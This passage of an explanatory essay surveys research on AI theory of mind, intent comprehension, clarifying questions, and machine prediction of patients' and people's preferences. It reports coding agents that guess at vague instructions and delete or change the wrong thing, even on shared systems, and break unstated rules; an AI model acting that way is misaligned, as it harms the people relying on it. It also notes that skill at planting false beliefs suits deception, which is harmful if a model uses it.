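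Fenoglio builds on Esposito's work but thinks that it explains only how a machine's words can enter a conversation, and not why some of them count as correct or justified. Fenoglio's answer is that people alone give the words this status, in an arrangement called "asymmetric communication". People judge the output and answer for it, as described earlier, and it has no standing except what they give it by taking it up. Meaning arises on the human side of the exchange. When a chatbot invents a flight, for example, Fenoglio would say that it has produced a fluent sentence without justification, which people have to catch, rather than that its reasoning has failed.

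No behaviour could count as evidence against this account, and Fenoglio says this is deliberate. Some models can report on their own internal states to a limited extent, but Fenoglio argues that even perfect reports wouldn't be commitments that anyone could hold the machine to. The machine's position would have to change so that other participants could challenge it, impose sanctions on it and withdraw its right to be believed.

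Both accounts are mainly about what people do with a machine's words. But in the airport example, the traveller speaks first, and she means something by her question before the machine replies. A machine that only answers "Yes" has misinterpreted her, regardless of who is responsible for the reply.

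## How well machines read beliefs and intentions

Researchers can count how often a particular machine misreads what people believe and want, and can see where it goes wrong, but this can't settle whether Searle was right. Most published results come from models older than the best ones now available, so a failure shows only that one model couldn't do something when it was tested.

### Where Sally will look

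Since the 1980s psychologists have tested theory of mind with a short story called the false-belief task. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, which requires the child to keep track of Sally's belief even though it is no longer true. A child who keeps track only of the marble will say the box. An airport attendant needs the same skill to see why someone booked on flight 718 is hurrying towards Terminal B.

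Language models can pass tests of this kind. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites 2024 work by Michal Kosinski on such stories. It also cites a study by Winnie Street and colleagues in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, did as well as human adults on questions about what one person thinks another believes.

These successes are weak evidence on their own, because training data contains many versions of the Sally story. Melanie Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote a program that builds new stories from simple events. Characters come and go, move things and tell each other what has happened, and the program records who knows what. The researchers then searched for stories the models would get wrong. Sahin and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 9% right on these stories and Llama-3.1-70B got none.

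GPT-4o would usually score higher, since the researchers chose these stories for their difficulty. Still, someone who understood why Sally looks in the basket should be able to handle an extra visitor or a text message, so the sharp drop in its score suggests that GPT-4o relied partly on the story's familiar pattern. It is less clear that people are different, since adults sometimes fail altered versions too, and a search for stories that one particular adult would fail might well find some.

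### Wider tests and newer models

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions, in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of psychological test. The Llama 2 models of 2023 got about half right, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80%. On the kinds of test that earlier benchmarks had used, average scores on individual questions clustered between 90% and 100%, so those tests no longer separate good models from very good ones.

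Most of the models' scores on emotions, desires and non-literal remarks were between 80% and 95%, but their typical score on questions about what another person can perceive was about 20%. Each question had four options, so guessing would have given 25%, which suggests that something drew the models to a particular wrong answer. The average score on desires was about 95% on one test but about 60% on the "Yummy-Yucky Task", which is about people's differing tastes.

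Trained annotators and experts decided the right answers, so a high score on emotions means that a model's answers closely matched theirs about characters in short written scenes. A model could score well and still fail to detect that the person typing to it is close to tears. GPT-5.1 also helped write the questions it later answered. The researchers had people check the questions, but the overlap is a reason to give little weight to small differences between models.

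### Making someone believe something

Answering questions about a story is easier than acting on what people believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could make others believe something. For example, a model might have to make Olivia think a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. The model can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but it can't tell Olivia anything. It has to let her see the clock go into the cupboard, send her away and then take the clock out.

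Six models and 40 people attempted such tasks in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of them and was the only model to beat the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored next below the people but was not reliably different from them. The people's results varied less across settings than any model's did, which is an advantage because the setting doesn't affect what Olivia can see.

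For most of the newer models, producing a false belief was much harder than answering questions about one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times worse when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so its ability was not confined to answering quiz questions. (It would also be useful to a swindler.)

The study's comparison of models with people is rough for two reasons. The researchers admitted only people who had passed two simple versions of the task, which probably raised the human score. The people also dragged pictures around a screen, while the models worked from text.

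### Playing against someone who adapts

A game can show whether a player uses what it has worked out about an opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of a few models, tested between August and October 2025.

In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by shirking when the employer won't inspect and working when the employer will. Every participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for the employee also learning from the program's choices. The researchers also had some models predict the employer's move first, then converted each prediction into the employee's best reply.

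| Player | Average points per round | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with predictions did about as well as people, and all others did worse. Without predictions, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so an employer that learned from experience had little trouble with them. People and GPT-5 each worked in about a third of the rounds.

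Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned much more once they had to make predictions. Having to predict seems to have stopped them from making the same choice every time, which helps against an opponent looking for patterns. A higher score in such a game is therefore not enough to show that a player has understood its opponent.

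The other game was rock-paper-scissors, against three programs of increasing sophistication. If your opponent has been playing rock a lot, you might expect another rock and play paper. An opponent who expects paper will play scissors, and if you expect scissors, you play rock. The best approach is to reason exactly one step further than your opponent.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. As the programs became more sophisticated, GPT-5's results improved, people's got slightly worse, and DeepSeek's got much worse. An analysis of the moves suggested that GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program, while people's adjustment was clear only against the simplest one.

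People had three seconds to choose each move and had to remember the earlier ones, while the models had a written record of the game and no such deadline. These advantages may partly explain why GPT-5 won. The opponents were also programs with no desires, although the researchers told the people that they were playing a real person. The game tests how well a player predicts an opponent's next move, whereas an airport attendant also asks what the other person wants.

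### A belief, a photograph and a line of code

None of these scores shows how a model reaches its answers. To find out, Sahin and colleagues examined two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They looked at its 1,920 attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is working on.

The researchers wrote pairs of stories. In one, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the other, she sees it move. For each head in turn, the researchers replaced its output on one story with its output on the other and measured how far this pushed the model towards a different answer.

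One group of attention heads, about two-thirds of the way through the model, responded to whether Alice's belief still matched the facts. A later group retrieved the street name. When both the state of her belief and the right answer changed, the two groups' combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers then replaced Alice with a photograph. Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, the truck moves, and the question is which street the photograph shows. They also tried a few lines of Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate copy of the list `a` and keeps the old values when `a` changes. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

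The model used largely the same heads in all three cases. The pattern of heads that mattered for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with the pattern for photographs, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers could also take the signal for "out of date" from one task and add it to another. A signal from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than one from the belief stories did, and a signal from code had about three-quarters of the effect. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. On code, the signal from belief stories had 36% of the effect of code's own signal.

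Human brains may work differently. In scans, the right temporoparietal junction responds more when people think about false beliefs than when they think about outdated photographs. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people have brain mechanisms specifically for thinking about minds, though some question this.

A general mechanism counts against treating success on the Sally story as proof that the model has a special faculty for understanding minds, since a machine that could only spot outdated records would succeed too. But it also makes it less likely that the model had just memorised stories about Sally, because those stories would not help with Python.

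A false belief is a kind of outdated record, so a system that treats it as one is partly right. People also apply general abilities to particular subjects. An accountant can understand tax even though she uses the same arithmetic for cricket scores. A functionalist wouldn't object to the same machinery having other uses.

Unlike photographs, however, beliefs guide what people do and can change with new information. Alice's belief and her wish for tacos will lead her to Elm Avenue, but if a friend calls to say that the truck has moved, she will go somewhere else. A system that understood beliefs would have to treat them differently from photographs in both respects. The stories in the experiment involved one change and two possible answers, so they were too simple to show whether the model does. Sahin and colleagues didn't test how it infers wants or intentions, and they allow that it may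 have other mechanisms that deal only with beliefs.

Some evidence links how well models reason about beliefs to how well they interpret speakers. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 open models on theory of mind and on implied or non-literal meaning. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its score on implied meaning better than two tests of general language ability did. Experiments on the models' internal activity gave suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

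We should expect this correlation if Grice was right that hearers work out implicatures by reasoning about speakers. But we should also expect it if some models are better than others at almost everything, and two language tests can't fully rule that out.

### Same aim, different words

Kunievsky and Evans offer a test of intent comprehension that doesn't require a story or an agreed right answer. If a traveller rewords her question, a machine that understands it should respond in the same way. If she wants something else, it should respond differently. Write $\tau(p)$ for the intent behind a prompt $p$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ for the probabilities of the model's possible responses to it. Then a model comprehends intent if, for every pair of prompts,

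$$\tau(p_i) = \tau(p_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) = \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

$$\tau(p_i) \neq \tau(p_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid p_i) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid p_j)$$

No real model is likely to do this perfectly, so they measure how close it comes. They collect many answers and split the variation into a part due to intent, a part due to wording, and a residual that occurs even when the model gets exactly the same prompt again.

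In an invented example, a chatbot estimates how many minutes it takes to walk to Terminal B or Terminal C. Each question has two wordings, and the chatbot answers each wording twice.

| What the traveller wants | Wording | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to Terminal B | Formal | 8, 12 | 10 |
| Time to Terminal B | Chatty | 12, 16 | 14 |
| Time to Terminal C | Formal | 18, 22 | 20 |
| Time to Terminal C | Chatty | 22, 26 | 24 |

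The average of all eight answers is 17. The average is 12 for Terminal B and 22 for Terminal C, each 5 away from 17, so intent contributes 5² = 25 to the variance. The average for each wording is 2 away from the average for its terminal, so wording contributes 2² = 4. Each answer is 2 away from the average for its wording, so the residual is also 4. The total is 33, of which intent accounts for 76%, and wording and the residual for 12% each. The chatbot mostly responds to where the traveller is going, but it also gives chatty people longer times for no good reason.

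Kunievsky and Evans's index is the harmonic mean of two figures. The first is intent's share of all the variation, here 25/33, or 76%. The second leaves out the residual and is intent's share of the variation that the request explains, here 25/29, or 86%. The index is then 81%. The second figure would be misleading alone. If 78% of the variation in a model's answers were residual, 20% came from intent and 2% came from wording, the answers would be mostly noise, and the index would be only 33%, yet intent would account for 91% of the explained variation.

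A chatbot can get a perfect score on this measure without giving a single correct answer. If it swapped the terminals, giving everyone bound for B the time to C and vice versa, all the percentages would stay the same. Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they want to know whether a model has picked up what someone is asking, and they intend the measure to be used alongside tests of accuracy. But a machine that reliably tells two kinds of request apart may still have misunderstood both.

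The researchers tried the method on five open models: three LLaMA 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion. The questions asked for estimates about transport, money, health, logistics and social events. The researchers produced ten wordings of each question by translating it through a series of other languages and back into English. The models gave almost 1.8 million answers.

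Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two small LLaMA models and about 50% in the other three. Size alone didn't explain the difference, since the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did nearly as well as the LLaMA model with 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording than the small ones, responding more to the whole prompt, including parts that shouldn't have mattered. Wording had the most influence on questions about social planning.

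These models date from 2024 and 2025 and were never the strongest available, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. A figure of 50% also doesn't mean that a model misunderstood half the requests, since someone who understands a question perfectly may still give a different estimate each time, particularly if there is no exact answer. The variation due to wording is more worrying. People who want the same thing may phrase it differently because of their dialect, schooling or first language, and a machine that responds to the phrasing may serve some of them worse.

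### When the request leaves something out

Machines cope more easily with a complete request that has been reworded than with one that is missing something, and people often leave things out. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the user's first instruction left out something the job turned out to need. An agent can then ask the user, look for the answer or guess.

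In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for information they need. They put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, refers to "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Agents usually discover such a gap only after starting work. They could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information whenever they asked about it. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

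| Model | Database, complete request | Database, had to ask | Programming, complete request | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The models could do the work, but they rarely found out everything they needed to know. The scores make them look worse at asking than they were, because an agent failed a task if it missed even one gap in its information. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so for only 14%. The researchers tested these models in early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

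An agent that guesses can do more harm than one that gives up. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs on simulated company systems, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction. In some they named the exact thing to delete, and in others they wrote only something like "the old one" when several things fitted. The agents could act without anyone's approval.

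When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Including runs in which the agents did nothing, the range was 27% to 46%. Vague targets caused most of the errors. 68% of the agents' actions were safe and correct when the instruction identified its target exactly, compared with 9% when the target was vaguest.

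Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could damage a system many people shared (64.0% of runs) as when it couldn't (65.5%). A sensible engineer unsure which database to delete would be much more careful with one that customers were using.

The agents asked a question in anywhere from 1.7% of runs, for DeepSeek-v4, to as many as 44.5%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. This difference shows that failing to ask isn't always a failure to understand. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier. The models were mostly small and cheap, so the rates may not apply to the best ones.

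*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the rules were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73.0 points. A user who checked only the result might never have noticed that the agents had broken the rules.

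In some of those runs, nobody had told the agent about the rule it broke. A person might break an unstated rule too, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often people do. It also gave agents no reply when they asked for information, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was left with an unfinished task.

Liu and colleagues removed part of that difficulty by making every missing requirement discoverable. In one of their examples, a shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to make the system try again. The records show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice. The owner wants each customer to pay once but doesn't know this is at risk, so asking the owner wouldn't help. The agent has to check the records.

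On 64 such tasks, the eight strongest models met every requirement at the first attempt far less often with the owner's partial instruction than with a complete one. Their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 64.1% to 10.9%, and the best performer, MiMo-v2.6-Pro, from 81.3% to 28.1%. After up to four attempts, with complaints from a simulated user in between, MiMo-v2.6-Pro reached 62.5%.

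In 72 of the 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent had mishandled evidence. In 21, it had run a test that revealed the problem but never fixed it. This is hard to explain as a failure to grasp ordinary language. The agents had the owner's words and the relevant facts but didn't combine them to work out what the owner needed. When told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, they met a share of requirements 16 to 34 percentage points higher on the first attempt than when told to follow it literally.

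Agents can also improve at asking questions. In a *HiL-Bench* experiment, training made a 32-billion-parameter model ask better questions and solve more tasks, and the improvement carried over between databases and programming. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering in 85.6% of cases where an instruction was vague. Across vague and clear cases together, it judged correctly 84% of the time whether a question was needed, so it wasn't simply asking every time.

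Models can be good at asking clarifying questions when that is plainly their task. In *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), models talked to a scripted user about a programming request with obvious omissions, and GPT-5-Coder recovered about 95% of the missing technical details. Noticing a gap halfway through a task, when the work seems to be going well, is evidently harder.

### What a fair comparison with people would need

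Most of these results on incomplete requests compare machines with an answer key, or with the same machines given a complete request. Human results on the same requests would matter a great deal, because if experienced engineers told to delete "the old one" also picked the wrong one half the time, the fault would lie mainly with the instruction.

A fair test would give people and machines the same request, the same files and the same chance to ask questions. Both would have enough time and a record of what had happened so far, unlike the players with three seconds to choose between rock, paper and scissors. Each question would count against whoever asked it, since too many questions burden a colleague. The people would all know the work, but someone with ten years on the team would perform very differently from a newcomer, because they share more common ground with the person making the request.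 The test should therefore include both, and give the machine the records that the longer-serving person has learned from.

Mistakes would also have to matter to the volunteers. An engineer who deletes the wrong database may lose her job, but a volunteer in an experiment loses nothing and might guess as freely as the agents did. Researchers who search for questions that the machine gets wrong should search just as hard for questions that people get wrong.

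The answer key is the hardest part of these tests to get right. In most of them, a researcher decided what the imaginary user wanted and then hid some of it. Real users could instead write down what they hoped for before making a request, then judge the responses without knowing which came from a person. Even then, some would realize they had wanted something they hadn't thought to write down.

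## Whether a machine could know what you want better than others do, or than you do

Medical researchers have tested people in a similar way for decades. When a patient is in a coma or has severe dementia, doctors often have to ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. To find out how reliable relatives are, researchers ask people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness, then separately ask their relatives to predict the answers. The relatives' accuracy can serve as a human benchmark for machines' predictions.

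### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine, and the surrogate has to predict whether the patient would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. Across all the scenarios, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would appoint, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

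The review found that surrogates were no more accurate when they had talked with the patient about the patient's wishes. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

A high score can also mean very little if most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

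$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the pairs agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed if the surrogates had said yes as often as they did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.18 is poor.

Surrogates may make some of their errors even when they know what the patient wants. A daughter, for example, may ask for a ventilator that she knows her father would refuse. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

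Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule based on opinion polls. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise won't. On the scenarios where they could make the comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates scored more than 68%.)

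So people who had known the patient for years did no better, on average, than a rule that used only the patient's prognosis. But the rule and the surrogates may have been right about different patients. The rule predicts what the majority wants, so it is wrong about every patient who disagrees, and those patients most need somebody who knows them.

### From Facebook likes to two-hour interviews

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, is an early and much-quoted comparison of machines with friends as judges of personality. It used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. A program predicted each person's scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the person's own scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by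 the person's Facebook friends. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), the program needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse.

The program did predict individuals, but not very precisely. As *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains, squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is 31% for the program and 24% for the friends. The friends could also report what they knew only through a ten-question form. And a personality score doesn't measure what someone wants. The attendant could know that a traveller is anxious and organised without knowing which terminal she needs.

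*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether a machine can get to know somebody. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered a long social survey. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the study's 2026 revision) received information about each person and had to answer questions as that person would, without having seen their answers to those questions.

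| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

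Demographic facts made the model almost no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while the interview added about ten percentage points. The model sometimes found an answer in the transcript and sometimes inferred it. If a participant mentioned being a full-time student, for example, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the model was describing the individual or just a typical American. They compared its answers with those of a simulation that had no information about the person. With only demographic facts, the model agreed with this generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61%. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73%.

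The model did much worse at predicting what people would do with money. In five games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the interviews and surveys didn't help. The model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's descriptions of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when it costs them money.

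An earlier version of this study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was the simulation's accuracy as a share of people's own consistency. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time and the simulation matches them 68% of the time, it scores 85%. The study didn't ask participants' spouses or friends to predict the same answers, so it doesn't show that the model knew anyone better than the people close to them did.

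Other simulations are only about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, trained without interviews or individual records, that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. This may be useful to a government, but it can't tell anyone what a particular person wants. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that a simulation can match the statistics of a population without matching how individuals vary. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of people don't make simulations faithful to individuals. Park and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a general rule, at least for survey answers, though not for the games.

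### Predicting what a patient would choose

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would use large surveys to find out how treatment preferences vary with traits such as age, religion and education, and then estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics object that it would treat patients as members of a group. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, this threatens a patient's autonomy, because medical decisions should reflect the patient's own values.

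In response to this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposes training a language model further on things the patient has written. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they are working on a prototype but haven't yet completed and formally tested one.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third used more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the most accurate was right 70.6% of the time.

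The models were more accurate than partners, but only slightly more accurate than always guessing "yes" would be. About 65% of Swiss respondents to the same survey programme said they would want resuscitation, so that guess would be right about 65% of the time. The models' advantage over partners may therefore come largely from predicting what most people want.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and Foong, 2025), fifteen workshop participants each taught a personal AI agent to speak for them about future care. The researchers report 86.7% agreement with the agents, but the group was far too small for a useful comparison with the 68% for relatives.

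Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped develop the Swiss system, have argued that a language model couldn't understand the reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether Grandpa wants treatment even if nobody knows why. Their reply is right when the model can predict the patient's choice well, but it is less convincing when the choice is new. If Grandpa refused a ventilator because he feared pain, he might accept a painless alternative, but if he refused because he didn't want to burden his family, he might not. A system that could predict only his answers to familiar questions couldn't predict whether he would accept the alternative.

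Nobody can check such a prediction directly when it matters. The patient can't answer, and may die if the doctors withhold treatment. Even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Researchers therefore rely on what healthy people say about imagined illnesses, which limits the evidence about relatives' predictions as much as machines'.

### What "better than you do" could mean

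A machine could know what you want better than you do in at least three senses. It could predict your choices more accurately than you can, foresee which of them you will regret, or work out what you would want if you knew more.

Predicting choices is the easiest of these to test. In Park and colleagues' study, people's own answers two weeks apart agreed more often than the model's answers agreed with theirs. But a machine could predict your next answer better than your last answer does, by ignoring your passing moods. If you say yes to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random, two of your answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a machine that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

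The Facebook study looked at outcomes in people's lives, including drug use and physical health, and found that the program's judgements predicted some of them better than people's own personality scores did. Those scores came from a personality questionnaire, which leaves out things people know about themselves, such as whether they take drugs every weekend. The result therefore doesn't show that the program knew people better than they knew themselves, though it is sometimes taken to mean that.

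Regret is harder to study because it comes later and depends on what happens. A man who refuses an operation might do well and never think of it again, or he might become ill and wish he had agreed. To foresee his regret, a machine would have to predict both his health and his feelings about it. It would still have to decide how much those later feelings should count, since his later self can't be asked when the choice is made.

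Wants can also rest on mistakes. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chances of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital. A program that predicts their stated wishes perfectly will reproduce any errors behind them. To work out what they would want if they knew the odds, it would have to predict an answer they have never given. A machine could sometimes do this better than the person, as when it has the information that flight 718 has moved and the traveller doesn't. But it would be much simpler to tell her about the change and find out what she wants then.

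### Why people usually have the last word

If the traveller says she wants a window seat, other people normally take her word for it. Philosophers call this first-person authority. The attendant has to work out what the traveller wants from what she says and does, but the traveller can usually tell without observing herself. She can still be wrong. A man may sincerely say he doesn't want a promotion, then sulk for a month when a colleague gets it.

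Some of a person's authority about what she wants doesn't depend on evidence. When a waiter asks a traveller whether she would like tea or coffee, she may make up her mind as she answers. Even if a machine predicted coffee from ten years of her receipts, the waiter should bring tea if she says tea. The prediction can't replace her decision, because there may be nothing definite for the machine to know until she decides.

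Psychologists have found that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate, and research showing that the order of questions can change how people describe their values. If a meaningless number can change what someone would pay, they probably had no exact price in mind beforehand. But this doesn't mean that people make up all their wants on the spot, since someone with a toothache wants it to stop however a dentist phrases the question.

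A machine might learn how a person would answer under each way of asking. It would then know something about her that she doesn't, but it couldn't conclude that one of the answers was what she had wanted all along. It could also use this knowledge to ask in the way that would get the answer it had predicted. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and, when they buy the products, concludes that they really like them.

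### The dieter and the cake

Suppose a machine never asks anything and only watches. Could it work out what someone wants if it watched for long enough? Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it couldn't do so from behaviour alone. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two. They write this as

$$p(R) = \pi$$

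where $R$ is the person's reward function, which says how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, $p$, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, $\pi$, is what she actually does in every situation. The machine sees $\pi$ and has to work out $R$, but it doesn't know $p$.

Take a woman called Nadia, who walks past the bakery every morning but eats cake whenever a colleague brings one to the office. Here are four explanations:

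| What Nadia wants | How she chooses | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|
| To lose weight | Well, except when there is cake in front of her | Eating the cake |
| To gain weight | Badly, except when there is cake in front of her | Walking past the bakery |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | None |
| Nothing | Automatically | None |

These explanations all predict the same behaviour, but they call for very different kinds of help. A machine that accepted the first would ask Nadia's colleagues to hide the cake, while one that accepted the second would drive her to the bakery. Watching her for longer wouldn't help the machine choose, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows what she would do in every possible situation. That includes what she would say, so telling everyone she is on a diet doesn't help either. On the second explanation, she is as bad at saying what she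 wants as she is at getting it.

Most people would say the first explanation is obviously the most sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that we can't choose between the explanations using Occam's razor, the principle scientists often use to pick the simplest of several theories that fit the same facts.

They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Suppose the shortest program that describes everything Nadia would do has 10,000 lines. Every explanation has to reproduce this behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The third explanation adds only a few lines, which give one point to whatever Nadia does and none to anything else, then choose the action with the most points. It is therefore about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. The first explanation also has to specify which of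 her actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which probably takes many more lines.

The second explanation is almost exactly as simple as the first, because it only reverses the wants and the planner. If $-p$ is the planner that treats any set of wants as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two minus signs cancel, so a machine can't use a preference for simplicity to work out whether Nadia wants to lose weight or gain it.

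These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also didn't prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. They argue that it is, citing how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. But the point about the minus signs doesn't depend on that argument, and it is a serious problem by itself. W. V. Quine made a related claim about language, that everything speakers do fits more than one translation.

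### What people assume about each other

People face the same problem with one another, yet we usually agree that Nadia wants to lose weight. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they are about what counts as choosing well.

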